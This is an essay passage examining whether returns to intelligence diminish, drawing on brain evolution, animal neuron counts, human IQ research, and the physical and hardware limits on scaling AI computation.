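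A small model shows how slowly returns would have to fall for this to work. Let a brain with N neurons and algorithms of efficiency q do an amount of cognitive work W = qN. If that work brings a fitness benefit B(W) and each neuron costs c, the brain stops growing when

q × B′(qN) = c

where B′ is the benefit of one more unit of cognitive work. Suppose the benefit is logarithmic, B = k ln W, so that each doubling of cognitive work adds the same amount. Then N = k/c, and q drops out. Better algorithms would leave the size of the brain unchanged. They would enlarge it only if returns diminished more slowly than this, and would shrink it if returns diminished faster.

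The model also shows a weakness in the argument, which is that brains could have grown because neurons became easier to feed. On the logarithmic curve, cutting c to a third triples the brain without any improvement in its algorithms. Meat or cooking could have lowered c, and fiercer competition between hominins could have raised k, the value of being clever. Growth for these reasons would still show that extra neurons had some value, but not that returns were falling slowly.

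Yudkowsky also argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly in the algorithms. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so enlargement alone would probably have taken much less time than human evolution did. The fourfold increase in brain size therefore shows "very little quantitatively" about what larger brains would achieve with the same algorithms. It is still evidence against the idea that each equal step in cognition always needs exponentially more hardware, since our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times as large.

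The other main caveat is that reproductive fitness is different from cognitive capability. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses as an example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Selection on brain size depends both on how brain size affects cognition and on how cognition affects the number of offspring, and we can't separate these effects using fossils. If people chose mates for seeming even slightly cleverer than their rivals, small gains in cognition could have brought large gains in fitness.

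Human achievements such as the Moon landing are also an unreliable measure of the power of one brain, because humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. If most of the gain over chimpanzees came from crossing a threshold into language, it might not be repeatable. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist, but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important ones.

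### The pace of brain growth

Yudkowsky also argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, hominin evolution should have slowed down, but the graph of brain size over time looks straight or slightly accelerating. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimated from skull volumes that *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* had about 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* about 62 billion, and *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals about 76 to 90 billion.

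Brain size grew less smoothly than Yudkowsky suggests. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that it stayed fairly stable from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Since growth resumed after 800,000 years of stability, a plateau in brain size is not good evidence that larger brains would bring no further benefit.

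Yudkowsky supports the argument with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(P)/s generations in a population of size P. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, they would have spread ever more slowly, and most would have been lost. This puts a lower limit on the gains in fitness, though again not in capability.

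Our evolutionary history may also have been unusually lucky, since nobody would exist to study one in which intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky answers this with an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If intelligence required several very improbable steps, then on planets where it did evolve, those steps should be spaced about equally through the planet's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and us are so short that they probably don't include one of these steps. On this reasoning, evolving from an ape's intelligence to ours was probably about as easy as it looks.

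### Neanderthals and shrinking brains

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, yet they died out while we survived. This is some evidence against the value of larger brains, but a species can become extinct for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The estimated number of neurons in Neanderthals also falls within the range of modern humans, so any advantage from size might have been small, and differences in how the brains were organised could have outweighed it.

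Neanderthals are more informative about limits on the body. Yudkowsky takes their large heads as a sign that ours are not right at the maximum size the body allows, either at birth or later. He infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains as such, which is what we'd expect at a stopping point in the evolution of brain size.

Neanderthals weaken one of Yudkowsky's other arguments. He says that if returns to selection for intelligence were falling, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, much as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. But humans had close rivals until fairly recently, and the gap between us and chimpanzees looks so wide partly because those rivals went extinct.

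Human brains may have shrunk, which is a harder problem for the argument. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the last 10,000 years. According to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, brains shrank more than the reduction in body size would predict. The evidence is disputed. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that brains shrank within the last few thousand years, but Villmoare and Grabowski re-examined the data in 2022 and found no such decline.

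If the decrease is real, Yudkowsky's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. He accepts that better algorithms may recently have led to brains that use fewer resources instead of larger brains, and that this would mean either the cognitive gains from larger brains or the fitness gains from better cognition had levelled off. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* similarly suggests that symbolic thought let people process less raw data and so manage with less brain tissue.

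Human brains could also have shrunk without any change in efficiency. A poorer diet would have made each neuron harder to sustain, and relying on other people's knowledge might have reduced the benefit of having more. Either change would lead selection to favor a smaller brain, even if a larger one would still have been more capable. Selection has reduced brain size before. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* estimates that brain mass fell on 10 of 70 branches of the primate family tree, always together with body mass. A recent decrease in human brain size would therefore be evidence that the extra tissue no longer improved survival and reproduction enough to make up for the resources it used, but it wouldn't show that larger brains had stopped being more capable.

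### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have bodies large enough to carry and feed much bigger brains than ours, yet neither has surpassed us in intelligence. Jacob Cannell, who has written about brain efficiency, takes this as a sign that the gains from brain size level off. This is a serious objection because these animals have escaped some of the limits that supposedly held humans back.

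For elephants, a good reply is the number of neurons in the cortex. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons in half the brain of one adult male African elephant and doubled the result. The table compares this elephant's brain with the others whose neurons Herculano-Houzel's laboratory has counted.

| | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
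|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as we do, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that these neurons help control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in many ways. The elephant's cortex has about twice the mass of ours but only a third of the neurons. That count is closer to the 8 or 9 billion they give for great apes than to ours, and great apes share some of the elephant's abilities, such as cooperating and recognising themselves in mirrors.

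An elephant's huge body makes food and skull size less of a problem, but its cortical neurons still get larger as they become more numerous, a limit that primates largely escape. At the general mammalian exponent of 1.69, an elephant's cortex would have to weigh about 17 kilograms to have as many neurons as ours, which is nearly four times the mass of the elephant's whole brain.

Whales are harder to explain this way. In 2009, when nobody had counted the neurons in a whole whale brain, Herculano-Houzel calculated that a false killer whale's 3.65-kilogram brain would have 212 billion neurons if it followed the primate pattern, but only 21 billion if it followed the rodent one. The low density of neurons in whale cortex made the smaller figure seem more likely. But Mortensen and colleagues later counted more neurons in the neocortex of pilot whales than humans have in theirs. If that is right,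 even the number of cortical neurons doesn't determine how intelligent an animal is.

The traits that selection favoured in each lineage probably matter as well. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that elephants and whales devote more brain tissue to bodily functions than humans do. A whale has no hands and can't light a fire, so being able to design a tool would not help it leave more offspring. A human-level mind in a whale's body couldn't build much either, so the absence of whale technology is poor evidence about whale capability. Still, these animals are a good reason not to expect large brains to be intelligent without neurons in the right places and selection for using them well.

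### Past the human point

In the model above, we can infer the slope of the benefit curve at only one point, the equilibrium, where B′ equals c/q. Selection compares only the variants that arise, so the size at which human brains stopped evolving to be larger is no evidence about the benefits of a brain ten times as large.

Hominin fossils add a short stretch of the curve below that point. Between roughly 30 billion and 86 billion neurons, the benefits of extra brain tissue continued to outweigh its drawbacks, so returns can't have run out at the level of an ape. But this is only about a threefold range, and algorithms, food and social life also changed, so nobody can derive a scaling exponent from it, let alone extend one to machines.

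Yudkowsky expects further gains mainly because there is "no known reason" for the difficulty of building intelligence to rise sharply just after the human level. He adds that human thinking is visibly inefficient in some ways, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. His starting assumption seems fair, because it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of useful intelligence fell exactly where biology stopped primate brains from growing larger. But a ceiling at two or ten times the human level would involve no such coincidence, and no brains at those levels have evolved for us to examine.

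## Differences in ability among living people

Researchers can compare living people, who differ in brain size and ability. If returns end just above the human range, they may already be diminishing among people at the top of that range.

Most of this research uses IQ scores, which make flattening hard to see. Test designers base the scale on rank, adjusting raw scores to form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a *standard deviation* (a measure of spread) of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people, which doesn't make them 30% more capable than average. As with the animals' test scores, a straight line between brain size and IQ could hide rising or falling returns.

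### Brain size and test scores

The first study to compare IQ with brain size on scans of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but it included only 20 men. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Repeating the analysis with different reasonable choices about whom to include and how to combine the results gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, three quarters of them no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting seems to have inflated the estimates somewhat.

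We can turn the correlation r into test points:

predicted difference in IQ = r × 15 × difference in brain volume (in standard deviations)

With r at 0.24, a brain one standard deviation larger than another predicts an IQ 3.6 points higher. The lowest and highest estimates of r give 1.5 and 5.6 points. This is a weak prediction for any two people. If their brains differ by that much, the one with the smaller brain will still score higher about 43% of the time. Brain volume accounts for r², or about 6%, of the variation in scores.

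Some of the correlation might not be caused by brain size. Richer parents, for instance, can give their children better food and better schools, which could raise both brain size and test scores. Comparing siblings removes many of these differences. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) compared siblings using brain scans from a sample of 1,022 people and head measurements from another of 2,698. The sibling with the larger brain or head tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.19 after correction for measurement error. By the same conversion, that is a little under three points per standard deviation. Earlier studies of fewer than 100 people had found no such tendency, but a correlation this small is easy to miss in so few people.

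Comparing siblings also helps with a subtler problem, which Lee and Morris (2025) explain in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*. If clever people tended to marry people with large brains, their descendants would inherit both traits together, even if neither caused the other. But children inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who gets the genes for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to get separate genes for a higher IQ.

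Lee and Morris give some genetic evidence that brain size affects intelligence. If it does, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, while many variants that raise IQ could work in other ways. The 24 strongest variants in a study of brain volume all affected IQ in the same direction as they affected volume. Of the 243 strongest variants for IQ, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction as IQ, compared with about 50% expected by chance. However, the first pattern weakens in larger studies. Lee and Morris suspect that brain volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions.

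A naive extrapolation from these figures would predict that doubling the brain adds 36 IQ points, since one standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average and doubling would add ten standard deviations. About one person in 120 already has an IQ of 136 or more, usually with a brain of fairly ordinary size. On this estimate, doubling the brain would raise IQ by less than the other differences between people already do.

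The estimate isn't reliable, though. Hardly anyone's brain is more than about 30% larger than average, and a line fitted to people within that range can't show whether the gains would stop at 50% larger or speed up. The estimate also assumes, as Hofman's ceiling does, that a larger brain would keep the present design.

### Unused genetic variation

Most differences in IQ have little to do with brain volume, so capability could perhaps rise without much more brain tissue. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that it could rise enormously.

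Hsu estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants affect cognitive ability, each by a tiny amount, and that the rarer version at each site usually lowers it. Suppose everyone has a one in ten chance of carrying the unfavourable version at each site, and all these versions do equal harm. The average person then carries 1,000 of them. The standard deviation is about √1,000, or 32, so someone with only 900 is about three standard deviations above average, in roughly the top thousandth of the population. If the effects add up, someone with none would be about 32 standard deviations above average.

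Hsu's own figure is about 100 standard deviations, from a simpler calculation that ignores how rare the unfavourable versions are. The chance that a person would avoid all 10,000 unfavourable versions is less than one in 10^450, so with either figure, the absence of such a person from history is no evidence of a biological ceiling.

Hsu supports the argument with examples from farming. Breeders have selected maize for its oil content for more than 100 generations, and the high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. These examples show that selection can move a trait far outside its original range. But oil content differs from intelligence because breeders can measure it directly, and a kernel doesn't have to use its oil to perform complex tasks.

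There are several reasons to doubt that human intelligence could move as far. The figure of 10,000 variants is rough, because it came from a few thousand people and the noise in the data was somewhat larger than the signal. Assuming that effects add up is a bigger problem. Hsu points out that two rare variants seldom occur in the same person, so interactions between them contribute little to the differences we observe. That is a good reason to expect simple addition to work for people alive today, nearly all of whom would have between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable versions in the example. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a short range, and the gains might shrink at 700 or 500 unfavourable versions, perhaps because skull size or energy becomes the main limit once most of the harmful variants have gone.

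Genes also affect intelligence through experience. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* argues that interactions between genes and environment make the causes of IQ much more complicated than those of height. Hsu's model averages over mostly favourable environments, so its genetic effects might not apply to people who grow up in very different ones.

Side effects could also limit the gains. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* found 92 genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence, mainly in pathways that regulate cell growth. Cancer is also a disorder of cell growth, and *Genetic variants for head size share genes and pathways with cancer* reports a genetic overlap between head size and cancer in a study of 80,890 people. This overlap doesn't prove that raising intelligence would cause cancer. Hsu argues that the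 unfavourable versions of genes are rare because natural selection has been removing them, in which case most would be safe to remove. But some may persist because they are useful elsewhere in the body, and removing those would lose that benefit.

Hsu's argument doesn't depend on achieving all 32 standard deviations. A quarter of them would put someone eight standard deviations above average, compared with Hsu's guess of six for von Neumann. IQ couldn't measure the difference, because it is based on rank and there is nobody to rank at that level. Still, it seems unlikely that the ablest people so far have reached the limit of what a human brain can do. This suggests that better-designed brains would be more capable, but it is much weaker evidence that bigger ones would be. A digital system would benefit from better design only if its builders found better algorithms, which more hardware alone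 doesn't guarantee.

### Selection over the past 10,000 years

If human ability had reached a genetic ceiling long ago, selection would have had little left to improve. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for recent selection in DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They searched for variants that became steadily more or less common in ways that migration and chance could not explain.

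A genetic score combining the variants that predict intelligence test scores today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The standard deviation is that of the genetic score among living people. Because the score predicts only a small part of the differences in IQ, this rise doesn't mean that people gained 11 IQ points.

It is unclear which trait selection favoured. Akbari and colleagues stress that for most of the period these people lived in societies without writing, where nobody could have taken such a test. The variants overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* adds that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance under Western education, which confounds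 their results.

The statistical support is also uneven. Akbari and colleagues found the same trend for years of schooling, a related trait with more data, when they used genetic effects measured in East Asia. Migration history was different there, so an error from West Eurasian migration is less likely. But they found only weak support when they used effects measured within families, which removes this source of error altogether. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) separately examined 7,244 people across five regions and found 31 significant signs of selection on any trait, against 479 in the larger study. A smaller sample should yield fewer, but the difference is large enough to make the choice of method a concern.

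Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants for brain volume. If the rise in the cognitive score is real, brains may have improved without getting larger, as we'd expect if more tissue was no longer worth the energy it used. They also cite evidence that selection in Iceland over the last century lowered the genetic score for schooling. Those variants presumably still helped people at school, but the people who carried them had fewer children.

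### Achievement and earnings at the top

Even if people could become much more able, the extra ability might not help them accomplish more. A popular version of this idea is that ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. Psychologists call this the *threshold hypothesis* when it is applied to creativity. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* found almost as many different thresholds as studies, which is hard to explain if a real threshold exists.

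Studies of achievement mostly find no plateau. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used four long-running surveys of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher ability in youth was associated with better results in most areas of work, education, health and social life, and nearly all departures from a straight line were too small to matter.

Surveys of the general population include few people at the very top, but the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed children who scored in about the top 1% by age 13. Hsu reports that the group's highest scorers later earned far more doctorates, patents and tenured university posts than its lowest scorers. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* also cites the study as evidence that early ability predicts rare achievements. A short test can therefore distinguish between people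 who are all far above the supposed threshold. Some of the advantage may come from opportunities that a high score brings, such as a place at a better university.

The relationship between cognitive ability and earnings does plateau. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. The University of Amsterdam (2023) lists luck and the social environment a person is born into among the possible explanations.

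This finding is compatible with earnings continuing to rise with ability, because Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able the high earners are, not how much the most able people earn. In a hypothetical country, every extra IQ point adds €500 to a person's yearly pay, and a lottery gives one worker in a hundred another €100,000. The lottery winners make up the top 1% of earners, and their average IQ is 100. The people just below them have the highest IQs in the country. Average IQ would therefore rise with earnings and then drop in the top 1%, although an extra IQ point is worth €500 to everyone. Real earnings also depend partly on luck, such as having family connections or joining the right company early. Some of the most able people also choose work that pays modestly, including much of science.

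The Swedish plateau may not be typical. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints the abstract of a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, who used similar data on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They found no plateau in either country, and ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Terviö's earlier draft on Finland alone, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), looked instead at average earnings by test score and found that they also keep rising up to the highest scores. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. The draft also cites a finding that about 7% of Finnish men with the top score in visual reasoning become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

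However, the steep rise at the top isn't good evidence of increasing returns. These studies rank people by percentile, and on a bell curve the gap in ability between the 98th and 99th percentiles is about 11 times the gap between the 50th and 51st. Earnings plotted this way would look steeper near the top even if each equal gain in ability added the same amount of pay. Pay can also exaggerate small differences, since a company choosing a chief executive or a star lawyer may pay far more for someone only slightly better than the next candidate.

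## Physics and hardware: which limits digital systems escape

Everyone in these studies has a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so comparing them can't show what a mind could do with millions of times as much power. Engineers can already supply a computer with that much. How much more they can supply depends on physics, the chip industry and what people are willing to pay.

### Size and power

The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, which can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts. That is enough power for about 52 million human brains, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin by 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates some of these figures from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images,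 and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site doesn't always run at full capacity, and its owner can divide it among many jobs, so a single AI system may use much less.

Our ancestors' brains took about 2.5 million years to triple in size. The record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

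The price of hardware is the main limit on this growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, 20 watts of data centre costs $880 to build. If the hardware lasts five years, it costs $6 billion a year per gigawatt, while electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700 million. Doubling the price of electricity would raise their combined cost by about a tenth. Finding enough electricity in one place can still be hard, because few local grids have a city's worth of power to spare.

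Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace. The four largest cloud companies invested $413 billion in 2025, 84% more than in 2024, and Quartz (2026) gives projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. If their spending kept growing 84% a year, after about ten years it would exceed the world's annual economic output.

The supply of chips is also growing too slowly to sustain the present growth in training computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computation used to train the leading language models grows fivefold. At these rates, unless training runs get longer, the largest runs' share of the world's chips will double each year. If that share were 1% now, it would reach 100% in under seven years.

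Like an ape's food supply, these limits stop growth at a point that can shift. For digital systems, that point depends on prices. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If that rate continued, the same amount of computing would cost a tenth as much in about six years.

### Energy per operation

The more energy a machine uses per operation, the less it gains from extra power. To compare chips with brains, we need to know how much computation a brain does, which nobody can measure directly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, instead estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to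 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software. Dividing these figures by the brain's 20 watts gives an estimate of its operations per joule.

NVIDIA, which makes many of the chips used for AI, publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its current Rubin chips. When training a network with 8-bit numbers, the data centre can perform 7×10^20 operations per second, or 7×10^12 per joule. Operations on shorter numbers are less precise but use less energy.

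| | FLOP per joule | Energy per FLOP, in femtojoules (10^−15 J) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, if 10^13 FLOP per second matches it | 5×10^11 | 2,000 |
| Brain, if 10^15 matches it | 5×10^13 | 20 |
| Brain, if 10^17 matches it | 5×10^15 | 0.2 |
| Rubin data centre, 16-bit | 1.6×10^12 | 600 |
| Rubin data centre, 8-bit | 7×10^12 | 140 |
| Rubin data centre, 4-bit | 1.4×10^13 | 70 |

On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain is about seven times as efficient as the chips when they use 8-bit numbers. On the lowest estimate, the chips are 14 times as efficient as the brain, and on the highest, the brain is 700 times as efficient as the chips. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes the brain as orders of magnitude more efficient than modern AI. That may be true of whole tasks, but the figures above don't show it for the hardware.

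The comparison is rough in other ways too. NVIDIA's figures are peak rates, which real training runs don't reach. Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computation that would probably be enough, and a more efficient program might need less. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has plenty of memory and can move data quickly.

"Operations" don't mean quite the same thing in the two cases, either. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that a person might take several minutes to multiply two long numbers. Even if it took only two minutes, the brain would use about 2,400 joules, more than 10^16 times what the chip uses. But this comparison doesn't show which is more efficient at tasks such as understanding a joke.

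### The Landauer limit and the room left in chips

Chips can get much more efficient before they reach the Landauer limit. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3×10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3×10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate how much room is left. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them, or 16 bits, and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits of information. Forethought, a research organisation, rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

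3×10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3×10^19 FLOP per joule

Chips now perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, close to the Rubin figures above. The ceiling is about 3 million times higher.

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) estimates that the smallest digital circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers needs roughly 10,000 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per multiplication, only 3.5 orders of magnitude would remain.

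Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency could improve only about 200-fold without a new kind of chip. Epoch AI reports that efficiency has been rising by about 40% a year. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take 16 years, and the full 3-million-fold improvement would take 44, if anyone found a way to achieve it.

In principle, computers could use less energy than the Landauer limit, which applies only when they erase information. A *reversible computer* would keep enough information to run each step backwards and recover the energy. However, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that statistical physicists view the idea as a non-starter. Takahashi and Hayashi also warn against ignoring the energy needed to prepare blank memory. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could store what it learned almost without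 using energy, but only because something else had already used energy to clear that memory.

The other way to get more computing is to build more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that this share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply 3,000-fold. Together these would multiply the power available for AI by 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude. These estimates deliberately ignore human constraints, such as the other uses people would have for the land. Producing 3,000 times today's energy supply would take a large share of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

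Six orders of magnitude from better chips and five from more of them would take digital systems far beyond biological limits, but the benefit would still depend on the scaling exponent. If all 11 orders went into making a system larger, the steep curve from the earlier illustration, with an exponent of 0.3, would leave about 0.05% of the reducible error. The shallow curve, with an exponent of 0.05, would leave about 28%. With only the two orders that present chip technology might offer, the shallow curve would leave 79%.

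### Speed and distance

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, by Cannell's figures, and the fastest axons carry signals at 100 metres per second. Chip clocks tick about a billion times a second, and chip wires carry signals at about half the speed of light. Chips therefore have both a cycle rate and a signal speed roughly a million times higher than the brain's, so in the time between two spikes or two clock ticks, a signal in either system travels about 10 centimetres, which is most of the way across a brain. Crossing a kilometre-wide data centre takes a signal about 7 microseconds, or nearly 7,000 ticks. Relative to its own speed, a large data centre is far more spread out than a brain.

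Faster signals alone also don't let a chip think a million times faster than a brain. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and uses it, while a chip usually has to fetch a network's connection strengths, called *weights*, from separate memory each time it uses them. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that a Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 22 terabytes a second, so reading the whole memory once takes 13 milliseconds. A network that fills the memory can therefore use every weight only about 76 times a second, which is no faster than many neurons can fire.

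Cannell estimates that the synapses of a human brain store about 10^15 bits. A network that large would fill about 430 Rubin chips, which would use about a megawatt. Those chips can do enough arithmetic for several hundred copies of the network, since each weight only has to be fetched once for all of them. Most of the hardware's speed would therefore go into running many copies at roughly human speed rather than making one copy faster. Designers can partly avoid this limit by using only part of the network at each step, or by spreading it over so many chips that the weights fit into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits.

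Moving data is an even bigger problem in training, when thousands of chips work on the same network and constantly exchange results. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled how large a three-month training run could get with the chips of that time. Above about 10^28 FLOP, the chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data. Extra chips would still speed up the run, but each would contribute less. Above about 10^31 FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months.

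The upper limit comes from work that has to happen in order. A network learns from text in batches, and has to finish one before it starts the next. For each batch, the calculation passes through the network's layers one at a time, then back again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's typical values give a rough idea of the largest possible run:

1. Each of 100 layers needs four multiplications of large tables of numbers. With a minimum delay of 9 microseconds for each, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
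2. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion batches. If each contains 4 million tokens, which are short pieces of text, the network can learn from about 9×10^15 tokens.
3. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per weight, so the network can have about 4×10^14 weights.
4. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, which makes about 2×10^31 FLOP in all.

More batches allow both more text and a larger network, so this limit grows with the square of the time available. A run lasting a year could be 16 times as large, and cutting delays to a tenth would raise the limit a hundredfold. The limit would also rise if networks could learn from larger batches or had fewer, wider layers. On optimistic assumptions about both, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the point at which chips begin to idle might be about a thousand times higher.

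Newer hardware moves data faster, but it also does arithmetic faster. NVIDIA now links 72 Rubin chips so closely that they behave as one, over a connection it rates at 3.6 terabytes a second. In the time a Rubin chip takes to receive one byte from another, it could do about 10,000 operations. Even fetching a byte from its own memory takes as long as about 1,600 operations, so the chip has to reuse each byte many times to stay busy.

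The largest data centres can already reach the lower limit. At the Rubin chips' 8-bit efficiency, a three-month run of 10^28 FLOP would need only about 180 megawatts if no chip sat idle. A run of 10^31 FLOP would need 180 gigawatts, and at $44 billion per gigawatt the data centres would cost about $8 trillion. Cost would therefore probably stop a company from training larger networks before the minimum delay did.

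### Whether the brain is already near the limit

On Carlsmith's middle estimate, Forethought's ceiling would allow about 600,000 times more computation per joule than the brain does. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limits of thermodynamics. Cannell thinks this is badly wrong, and that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit for its size. If Cannell is right, hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room to improve, and AI would be unlikely to far surpass people soon after matching them.

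Cannell's argument begins with reliability. At the bare Landauer limit, heat would corrupt a bit about half the time, so a reliable bit needs around 50 times as much energy, or about 10^−19 joules. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each a nanometre long, and assumes that every tile uses up this much energy to pass a bit along. The brain has about 10^18 nanometres of wiring, which carries roughly 10 bits a second:

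10^18 nm × 10 bits per second × 10^−19 joules per bit per nm = 1 watt

Synapses also need energy. Cannell calculates that a synapse needs about 100,000 electric charges to multiply with 8-bit precision, because each charge is so noisy. That adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so by this estimate the brain doesn't waste much energy. Using the same method, Cannell estimates that the graphics chips of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limit.

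The main reply is that the laws of physics do not require most of this energy use. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, points out that a bit can hold a lot of energy without losing all of it when erased, because a well-designed device could recover most of it. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving information, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Digital multiplication with the same precision as a synapse could in principle use less than a ten-thousandth of the energy Cannell allows. Cannell answered that the limit was meant only for conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and conceded that the wording should have made this clearer.

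Cannell's limit is doubtful even for ordinary wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) explains that chips waste energy in their wires because they send signals at the same voltage they use to switch transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but less than one millivolt is enough to send a readable signal down a wire. The energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, so a voltage nearly a thousand times higher than necessary wastes almost a million times as much energy. Engineers have demonstrated a few possible solutions in laboratories, including tiny voltage converters, but Byrnes does not expect chip factories to adopt them soon.

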